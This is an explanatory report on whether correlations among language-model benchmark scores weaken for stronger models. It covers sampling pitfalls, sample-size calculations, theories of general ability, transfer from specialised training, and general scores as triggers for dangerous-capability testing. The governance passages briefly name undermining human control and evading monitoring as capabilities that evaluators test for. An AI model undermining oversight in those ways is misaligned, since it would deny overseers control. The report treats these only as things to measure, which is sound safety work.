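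Korneev and colleagues also analysed the real scores of 11,335 military recruits in three ways. With simple totals, residual variance fell as ability rose on all four tests, the opposite of what Spearman's law implies. Totals rescaled to a normal curve showed weak signs of differentiation. With scores that took account of each question's difficulty, residual variance fell as ability rose on three of the four tests. The scoring method largely determined the result, because the three analyses used almost the same answers; the last excluded only the 1.4% of recruits who seemed to be guessing.

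An influence that lowers all of a test taker's scores can also make abilities look less correlated in more capable people when they are not. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) simulated samples of 10,000 people who each took 15 tests. The simulation multiplied all of a person's scores by the same number between 0 and 1, to represent an influence such as illness or low motivation. People with a strong disturbance scored low on everything, which raised the correlations among low scorers. The share of variance explained by the first component therefore fell as ability rose, although the underlying abilities were simulated without any such pattern.

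In simulations where most people had a slight disturbance and a few had a severe one, 81% of 1,000 samples met all the newer criteria for differentiation. No sample without disturbance met them all. Sorjonen and Melin do not claim that this explains every earlier finding. They add that the disturbance could itself be a real weakness in some general mental process. Differentiation would then be genuine, and the simulation would describe its cause.

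A similar disturbance could affect a language model's scores if the testing software used the wrong prompt format or cut off answers too early. The model would score badly on every benchmark and fall into the weak group, where its uniformly low scores would raise the correlations. Researchers can reduce this risk by reading samples of the models' answers and repeating failed runs. For skew and selection, the best safeguard is to simulate data that have no differentiation but otherwise resemble the real scores, and check whether the same analysis finds an effect.

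### Near-copies and uneven test conditions

Sha and Zhao's data show how far near-copies can shrink a sample. Their more than 8,400 model evaluations came from only about 700 model families, an average of 12 per family. A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of what this means:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of evaluations, m is the number per family, and ρ measures how similar members of a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.8, then 8,400 evaluations carry about as much information as 860 independent ones. Strictly, the formula applies to averages, and the loss of information may differ for correlations.

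Near-copies can also change the correlation itself. Suppose a group of strong models consists of 50 versions of one system and 50 of another, with little difference among the versions of each. Mathematics and programming scores will correlate at nearly +1 if one system is better at both, and at nearly −1 if each system is better at one. Either correlation reflects a single comparison between two systems, even though the group contains 100 models.

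The mix of models also affects correlations in real data. In Sha and Zhao's study, the competition mathematics benchmark MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, had a rank correlation of 0.50 across 4,576 models. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the change of sign largely to the different model sizes in the two samples. But adjusting for size within the subset left the correlation at −0.63, so something else about the choice of models probably contributed.

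The simplest remedy is to keep one model from each family. An analyst who wants to use every model can instead estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole families, so that 50 copies enter or leave the calculation together.

Differences in how models are tested also distort the correlations. Akhtar and colleagues found that one benchmark may have several leaderboards, with different scoring rules or different instructions for the AI system that grades the answers. If these differences are unrelated from one benchmark to the next, they add noise and lower the correlations. But if one company gives its model extra attempts or better tools on every benchmark, that model's scores all rise together, which raises the correlations.

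Inconsistent testing could make correlations appear to weaken among stronger models. If the strong models' scores come from many companies' own reports while one laboratory tests all the weaker models, the strong models' scores will contain more noise, which lowers correlations. The reverse arrangement could hide a real weakening. Adjusting the scores afterwards is difficult because reports often leave out details of the test conditions, so the only dependable remedy is to run every model through the same software under the same rules.

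### What an adequate test would involve

Most of these problems have a known solution, and a single study could combine them:

1. Before looking at the results, the researchers publish a plan that names the models, the tests, the statistical method and the size of decline that would count as differentiation.
2. They choose models from as many separate families as possible, all released within a short period, so that they do not confuse ability with release date.
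3. They run every model with the same software, instructions, tools and limits on answer length, and they save the answer to every question.
4. They include questions hard enough for the best models to fail and easy enough for the weakest to answer.
5. They measure general ability with a separate set of tests and leave those tests out of the main analysis.
6. They put all the models on one scale and estimate how the raw loadings and residual variances change with general ability.
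7. They repeat the analysis on simulated data without differentiation, with the same skew, ceilings, missing scores and model families as the real data.

The separate tests in step 5 prevent the negative correlations that arise when researchers group models by their total score. These tests should cover several kinds of task. If researchers measured general ability with only a mathematics benchmark, their strong group would be the models that are good at mathematics, possibly because of specialised training.

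Models' answers to individual questions show which questions still separate strong models, and they let researchers estimate the noise in each score. Without them, a rise in residual variance could mean either that models had become more specialised or that the tests had become less reliable.

Suppose the loadings fall by 0.06 for each unit of general ability in the real data. If the simulations without differentiation regularly produce falls of that size, the study has found no evidence of differentiation. If only 1% of them do, skew and ceilings are an unlikely explanation. But the simulations can rule out only the problems that the researchers include, and the work of Korneev and colleagues suggests that one of these should be who is missing from the sample.

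Advance planning is the easiest of these steps, and Zhu has already shown that it is possible, by setting a threshold for the date adjustment beforehand. It matters because the analyst has many defensible choices: between percentages and ranks, between one row per model and several, and between a cut at the median and one at the top quarter. These choices could all give different answers, and an analyst who tries them all will probably find one that shows a decline.

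### How many models it would take

The usual advice on sample size in AI research is meant for a simpler task than testing for differentiation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites Perlitz and colleagues' recommendation to use at least ten models of varying performance when estimating how well benchmarks agree. With its own 15 models, the paper calculates a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero. That is precise enough to tell strong agreement from none, but a test of differentiation has to distinguish between strong correlations of different sizes.

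Fisher's transformation, which gave a rough test of Krakauer's results, also shows how many models this takes. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 among weaker models and 0.7 among stronger ones, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

1. Convert the correlations. An r of 0.8 becomes 1.099 and an r of 0.7 becomes 0.867, a difference of 0.231.
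2. Divide 2.80 by this difference, which gives 12.1. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.
3. Square the result, double it because there are two groups, and add 3. This gives about 296 models in each group.

The number depends strongly on how large the decline is:

| Correlation in weaker group | Correlation in stronger group | Independent models needed per group |
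|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | about 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | about 296 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | about 99 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | about 55 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | about 18 |

The last row uses the average correlations that Krakauer reports for March 2023 to March 2024 and for September 2024 onward. A fall that large would be detectable with 18 independent models in each period, but Krakauer had eight in the first and four in the second.

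A decline of the size found in people would be harder to detect. Among the Irish schoolchildren, the first-component share was about 7 percentage points lower in the high group. If twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.80 among weaker models, a gap that size would lower the average to about 0.72 among stronger ones, and detecting it would take roughly 430 models in each group.

These numbers apply to one pair of benchmarks. A study with twelve benchmarks might need fewer models, because averaging over its 66 pairs removes some of the noise. The reduction is limited because the same models appear in every pair. A method that uses the whole range of ability would also need fewer models than a comparison of two groups. Family resemblance among models and range restriction both increase the number needed.

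### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have grouped language models by ability on separate tests and checked whether the general factor weakens. Sha and Zhao come closest. They ranked 4,576 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard by their combined score on six benchmarks. They moved a window of 500 models up the ranking, 200 places at a time, and calculated the effective dimensionality in each window.

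Effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. For six equally correlated benchmarks with equal variances, it equals 6 / (1 + 5r²), so these values would correspond to average correlations of about 0.50, 0.81 and 0.53. Taken at face value, abilities became more closely related over most of the range and less closely related at the top. Only the change at the top would fit Spearman's law.

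As a check, Sha and Zhao rescaled each benchmark to have the same variance in every window, and the initial fall became stronger. They also drew repeated samples of 300 models from the strongest group and from the fairly strong group below it. Effective dimensionality averaged 2.68 in the strongest group and 1.60 in the other, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.35 for the difference. They suggest that the strongest models are more varied because developers trained them differently, some concentrating on reasoning and others on following instructions.

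The main weakness is that the researchers used the same six benchmarks to sort models into windows and to calculate the correlations. This lowers the correlations within each window, as it does when psychologists split people by total score. The size of the effect also depends on how spread out the combined scores are within a window. If those scores followed a normal curve, they would be about five times as spread out among the top 500 models as among 500 in the middle. Differences in correlation between windows could therefore come from how the researchers divided the ranking.

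Effective dimensionality makes this harder to notice because it does not distinguish positive from negative correlations. Sha and Zhao interpret its initial fall as a sign that scores became more positively correlated, but a dominant component that describes a trade-off between benchmarks would lower it too.

The checks do not solve these problems. Rescaling a benchmark that is close to its ceiling enlarges the noise along with the real differences, and resampling individual models treats near-copies as independent. The paper also contains careless errors, such as giving the decline on SWE-bench as 28% in the text and 17% in a figure caption, and leaving placeholder identification numbers in several references. The results justify running a better test, but they are not reliable evidence for or against differentiation.

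Existing data sets each meet some of the requirements for that test:

| Source | Models | Answers to individual questions | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | 4,576 | Yes | Many near-copies, and only openly available models |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | Yes | Far too few models |
| Zhu | 96 with complete scores | No | Too few for two groups |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | 757 with release dates | For five benchmarks | Different models took different benchmarks |

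*The Price of Intelligence* leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several, because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to analyse the variation that remained after accounting for general capability.

The leaderboard data are the most promising. *AI Cartography* has already analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 of these openly available models. A researcher could keep one model per family, use some of the benchmarks to measure general ability, and test for differentiation on the others. Both measurements would be rough because there are only six benchmarks. The data also end in March 2025, so the result would not cover the strongest current models.

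For those models, the main limit is how many exist. Zhu's July 2026 sample had 107 configurations in its stronger group and 302 in its weaker one. Even if every configuration were independent and had complete scores, a comparison of one pair of benchmarks would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.80 to 0.65, and would probably miss a fall to 0.70 about half the time.

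## Why benchmark scores rise together

More data could show whether correlations weaken among stronger models, but not why they are so high. If one underlying ability drives every score, the correlations should last. If they are high only because companies have worked on every skill at once, they could weaken as soon as companies set different priorities. Psychologists have argued for a century over a similar question about people, and their three main explanations lead to different predictions for models.

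### A common cause, shared parts or mutual help

Spearman proposed that scores on different tests rise together because they share a common cause, which he called g. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare g in this view to temperature, which makes poor thermometers rise and fall together. They contrast it with an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause it. Their main objection to the common cause is that a century of research has produced no agreement on what it is. For language models, an obvious candidate is the amount of computation used in training. If that is the cause, scores should be much less correlated among models trained with equal computation.

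The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, he assumed that the mind has many small elements, called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If the bonds are independent and equally important, and the tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of them, the expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂). This matches the one-factor model, in which the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, here √p₁ and √p₂.

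Each benchmark would have to draw on about 79% of all the elements to produce Zhu's average correlation of 0.79. That seems like too many for tests as different as physics problems and customer service, unless a few widely used skills matter far more than the rest.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory holds that many tests require the same general processes, such as controlling attention, along with skills specific to each kind of test. Burgoyne (2022) describes the general processes as a bottleneck because people who are weak in them will probably do badly even if their specific skills are good. Among people who get past the bottleneck, specific skills make more difference, so the theory predicts ability differentiation. Kovacs reports that simulated scores based on this theory fit a general factor even though the simulation contains no single general ability. But Troche (2021) tested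 the theory on people and did not find the predicted pattern, at least for the processes studied.

A language model's performance might be limited mainly by how well it follows instructions or keeps track of a long problem. Better training in those skills should raise many benchmark scores at once, whereas training in a specialised skill should help only on tests that use it.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities strengthen one another as they develop. Language helps children reason, for example, and reasoning helps them learn language. In the model van der Maas and colleagues describe, each ability eventually settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. If two abilities each contribute a fraction c of their level to the other, their correlation is 2c / (1 + c²), even if their limits are unrelated. When c is 0.5, the correlation is 0.80. With twelve abilities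 that all help one another, a c of only 0.07 gives an average correlation of 0.63.

Some evidence from people supports this. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners improved more at vocabulary. In language models, abilities would have to strengthen each other during training, for instance if learning to program made mathematics easier to learn. Correlations should then grow as training proceeds.

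Correlations alone cannot show why benchmark scores rise together. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings predict exactly the same correlations. Finding ability differentiation would not settle the question either, because mutualism and process overlap can both produce it. But language models have an advantage over people as research subjects, because researchers can train a model in one skill and see what else improves.

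### Deep and contingent generality

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines a similar question about AI companies. It starts with a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, Epoch AI kept the best score. It then rescaled the percentages to spread out the extremes and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive and fairly even weights across the benchmarks.

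The second component had positive weights on The Agent Company, a test of simulated office work (0.42), on two tests of computer use (0.37 and 0.35), and on the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). It had negative weights on a video test (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

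This component is weak. It was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores may have exaggerated it. A model's nearest neighbours often come from the same company, so using their scores to fill gaps can make that company's models look more alike than they are. The negative weights also don't show that Claude became worse at mathematics in exchange for being better at office work. Removing the first component forces a mix of positive and negative signs in what remains, as it did with Krakauer's residuals.

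Epoch AI uses the result to contrast two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, so a developer that improves it raises performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, as long as the companies that put the most work into one ability also put the most into the others.

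When developers specialise, the correlations stay high in the deep world, because a company that concentrates on programming also gets better at mathematics. In the contingent world, that benefit does not carry over, and the correlations fall. For example, suppose differences in companies' overall resources contribute 0.8 units of variance to each score, and differences in priorities contribute 0.2. Two benchmarks then correlate at 0.80. If priorities diverge until they also contribute 0.8, the correlation drops to 0.50, even though no model has become worse at anything. It would rise again if the companies copied one another's priorities. If the strongest models came from the most specialised companies, the decline could be mistaken for ability differentiation, although specialisation would be the cause.

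Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, though they might spend as much even if that data improved other skills too. A cleaner test would check whether scores on an unusual task, absent from every model's training, still followed the general factor, but this is hard for outsiders to run because they don't know what the training data contain. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

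### How much model size explains

Size is one possible common cause that researchers can measure. Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes evaluating logical formulas and detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation was 0.64, with a range from 0.11 to 0.93. Kearns removed the effect of size in three steps:

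1. For each subtask, fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of the parameter count, starting from the score that guessing would give.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the real one.
3. Correlate what is left across subtasks.

After adjustment for parameter count, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue dropped from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. So size accounts for part of the general factor, but three-quarters of the average correlation remains. A general factor also remained when Zhu and Krakauer adjusted for release date. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale. Two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, which could explain some of the remaining correlation.

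Kearns also built a "structured capabilities model", which includes model size in the factor analysis instead of subtracting its effect beforehand. It assumes each language model has five abilities, which determine its scores through S-shaped curves. Each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the parameter count and partly on other influences. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In the structured version, the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

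The thesis's results count against that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curves but without size gave nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So rescaling the scores broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The five factors can also correlate with one another, so a more general factor could still underlie them, as with the three factors Burnell and colleagues found.

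Kearns then tested how well the abilities predicted unseen subtasks. The test hid one subtask at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. It used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the hidden subtask to learn how the abilities related to it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. These were the average squared errors on the rescaled scores:

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
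|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error came from a single subtask, which involves working out from a timeline of someone's day when that person could have done something else. Parameter count predicted far worse than either method. This result is more informative, because parameter count should have predicted nearly as well if the general factor were little more than a proxy for size.

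### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers also differ in how well they prepare their models for particular tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed much of that difference by fine-tuning a separate copy of each model for each benchmark before testing it, using the same practice examples for every model. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering areas such as language understanding, mathematics and medicine. They then compared the resulting rankings with those of the original models.

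The study measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The largest disagreements shrank most. Average agreement between Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first-component share increased from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone.

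Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by teaching every model the same thing. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For models without instruction training, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (0.78). The agreement was weaker for instruction-trained models (0.51), which Burnell and colleagues had also found to be worse at predicting text.

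Uneven preparation therefore seems to be a major reason why benchmarks disagree. If correlations fell among recent models, this could be because companies had begun preparing their models for different tasks, while the models' capacity to learn remained as general as before. Both of Epoch AI's worlds could then be partly real. How much a model can learn would depend mostly on one dimension, which rose with training computation in this study. What the model can do on release would also depend on what its developer chose to teach it.

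The study is limited evidence about today's strongest systems. Its models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a spread wide enough to produce high correlations by itself. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and none involves long tasks with software tools. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to help more than a fifth of the models, which may have made the agreement look better. Repeating the experiment on leading commercial models is difficult because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them.

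### What specialised training carries over

Training experiments give the most direct evidence on whether skills are separate. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as giving a correct answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with answers checked automatically, and another on open-ended conversation, with a second model scoring its replies.

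| Benchmark | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics practice raised the programming score by 24 points, although the practice problems included almost no programming. Conversation practice raised it by the same amount. The most likely explanation is that both kinds of training brought out a general skill the model already partly had, such as working through a problem before answering. On the conversation test, however, mathematics practice produced less than half the gain that conversation practice did. The differences in science scores are small enough to be noise on a test of about 200 questions.

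The training method also affects whether scores rise together. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test in which they trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a programming test from 29.7 to 40.6 and left its instruction-following almost unchanged. Training it to copy a stronger model's worked solutions lowered its programming score to 21.9 and its instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3. Specialised training by copying would weaken correlations much faster than reinforcement learning, because it damages other skills while improving the chosen one.

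*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer when comparing 18 models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Training on mathematics or programming raised scores in the other, but models trained on either or both gained nothing on law, finance and medicine (−0.27 points). Results varied widely, from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 30 within the trained field. The researchers also ran more controlled experiments of their own, but the results depended on the starting model. Mathematics training lowered one model's scores in other fields by 1.81 points and raised another's by 1.41.

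Much of the disagreement with Yin and colleagues may come from what the models had learned beforehand. Yin and colleagues began their main experiments with a model that had little practice at answering questions, so almost any training could teach it something useful across tasks. Many of the models that Hu and colleagues studied had already learned step-by-step reasoning from a stronger system. If models learn general skills first and mostly specialised ones later, correlations could weaken as training continues, but no study has tracked transfer through training closely enough to establish this.

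Even an advanced model can improve broadly within one field. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores by 4.7 to 20 points on all six outside benchmarks. Four of these came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks. But all six involve coding or command-line work, and the researchers' employer, Surge AI, built the training tasks, so the study doesn't establish how far the gains extend. The paper also cites earlier work by the same group, in which training on office tasks that involved no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, from 20.5% to 26.3%.

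The mutualism formula roughly estimates how such transfer affects correlations. Suppose companies put unrelated amounts of training into two skills. If half of each gain carries over to the other skill, the scores will correlate at 0.80, compared with 0.20 if only a tenth carries over. Companies that specialise in mathematics or programming may therefore continue to rank similarly on both, while their rankings in law or medicine become less similar to those.

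## Predicting dangerous capabilities from general benchmarks

If training in one field often improves performance in others, a model may gain dangerous capabilities that its developer never set out to teach, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing for these directly requires domain experts and a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. General benchmarks take much less work, and developers run them anyway. Developers and regulators therefore use general scores to decide which models need dedicated tests, and forecasters use them to estimate when models will become dangerous.

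### General scores as a trigger for closer testing

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses general benchmarks to decide which models to test directly for dangerous capabilities. It covers five such capabilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, doing expert-level work autonomously, undermining human control, and manipulating people on a large scale. Microsoft first runs benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering, and planning with tools. Evaluators then directly test only the models that do well enough, using extra training, better prompts and added tools to find out how much each model can do.

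Microsoft repeats the first check at several points in training, before release, and then at least every six months. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, which limits ceiling effects. The check works only if a model cannot become dangerous in one of the five areas while remaining ordinary in all six general abilities. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator for now, but plans to move towards testing directly for the dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

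Another approach is to compare a new model with an earlier one already judged acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an earlier model that its developer judged safe enough to release. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses similar reasoning. Developers who sign the code must have independent evaluators test their models, but according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can claim an exemption by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly on the basis of comparable benchmark scores. Such comparisons are weaker evidence of safety when the benchmarks are less closely correlated with dangerous capabilities.

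Laws often rely on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26. But the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has proposed combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks for specific risks.

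Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to general capability in two places. Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. General progress also helps define the policy's threshold for the automation of AI research, which Anthropic would consider crossed if overall AI capabilities began to improve at twice the earlier rate and automation was a plausible cause. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on what people could do with a model's help rather than on general scores, for instance whether it would significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

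A post on the forum LessWrong, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, points out that companies justify releases partly by putting an upper limit on a model's risk. A low general score can support such a limit, because a model that fails at basic science is unlikely to be an expert in weapons. The strongest models now score high on most general tests, so those scores can't be used to limit estimates of their risk.

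### Weaker correlations and prediction errors

Correlations can weaken for different reasons, only some of which make predictions less accurate. If two standardised tests, one of general ability and one of a dangerous capability, each have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, they correlate at 0.81. The best straight-line prediction of one score from the other then has a typical error of √(1 − 0.81²), or 0.59 standard deviations.

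In a group of models whose general ability is only half as spread out, range restriction lowers the correlation to 0.52. But the scores also vary less, with a variance of 0.3925 instead of 1. The typical error is √(0.3925 × (1 − 0.52²)), or 0.54 in the original units, slightly smaller than before.

Greater specialisation could produce the same correlation. If general ability varies as much as in the full group but the residual variance is four times as large (0.76 instead of 0.19), each test has a variance of 1.57 and the correlation is again 0.52. But the typical error is 1.07, twice as large as in the narrow group.

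| Group | Spread of general ability | Residual variance | Correlation | Typical error | Chance of ranking two models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Narrower range | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 67% |
| More specialised | 1 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 67% |

The last column gives the probability that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher general score also has more of the dangerous capability. For normally distributed scores, this probability depends only on their correlation r and equals ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

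The fall from 0.81 to 0.52 alone therefore does not show whether general scores have become less safe to rely on. In the narrower group, general scores still predict how dangerous each model is as accurately as before, but it is harder to tell which of two similar models is more dangerous. In the more specialised group, the predictions are much less accurate.

Larger errors are a particular problem for a trigger like Microsoft's. Suppose a developer has measured general ability precisely and skips direct testing when the chance of a dangerous score is 1% or less. If the residual variance is 0.19, the standard deviation is 0.44, and the developer skips models whose expected score is at least 1.01 below the danger level. If the residual variance then quadruples without the developer noticing, a model at the cut-off has a 12% chance of a dangerous score. Among 20 such models with independent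 residuals, the chance of missing at least one dangerous model rises from 18% to 93%. The developer could restore the 1% risk by lowering the trigger, but would then have to test many more models directly.

When Zhu predicted hidden benchmarks from the average of the other eleven, 23% of the variance remained unexplained, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.48 standard deviations. This gives only a rough idea of the errors in practice, because none of the hidden benchmarks measured a dangerous capability and the figure pools weak models with strong ones. To find out whether a trigger is becoming less reliable, researchers would need to check whether the errors are larger among the strongest models.

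### Which general measure to use

The prediction also depends on which measure of general capability it starts from. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss is better. It does not saturate as easily as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

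Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important here is that loss does not register anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The following figures, which 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article, compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

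| Model | Pretraining loss | General index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These cases show that loss can fail badly as a predictor of capability when companies change the later stages of training. Kaplan chose them to make a point, though, so they are not evidence of how well loss predicts capability in general.

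Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is, because customers do not pay for a low loss. A company could lower its score on a general index only by releasing a worse product or misreporting its results. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could make the models less safe.

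In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think developers could game the measure. Their example is an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They would still welcome a limit on loss as one part of a larger set of rules. Pachocki himself acknowledged that loss is detached from evaluations that developers can act on, and a loss of 0.225 does not show whether a model can attack a computer network.

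Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general index measured after training, targeted tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the companies and test models before release. Such access matters for any trigger based on general scores, because the strongest models are often not public. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

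### Forecasting when a capability will arrive

A general score can also help predict how well future models will do on tests that few models have taken. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reduced the standard benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few principal components, then used these to predict performance on agent tasks, where a model has to take many steps on its own. The predictions were accurate for models such as GPT-4, even though the benchmarks did not involve agent tasks.

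Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extended this approach by first predicting a model's general score from its release date. The score was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. The paper then used that rating to predict results on three agent benchmarks, which covered software engineering, AI research and hacking competitions (Cybench). It made separate forecasts for agents with basic tools and prompts and for agents that developers had carefully optimised, since the same model can perform very differently in the two conditions.

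Such forecasts can go wrong at either step. The general score may grow faster than expected, or a benchmark may stop correlating with it. There is good evidence that growth has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If the older trend put a threshold two years away, models would reach it in about 13 months at the new pace.

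METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with AI research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a sign of automated research. The central estimate is at that level, but the interval extends well to either side.

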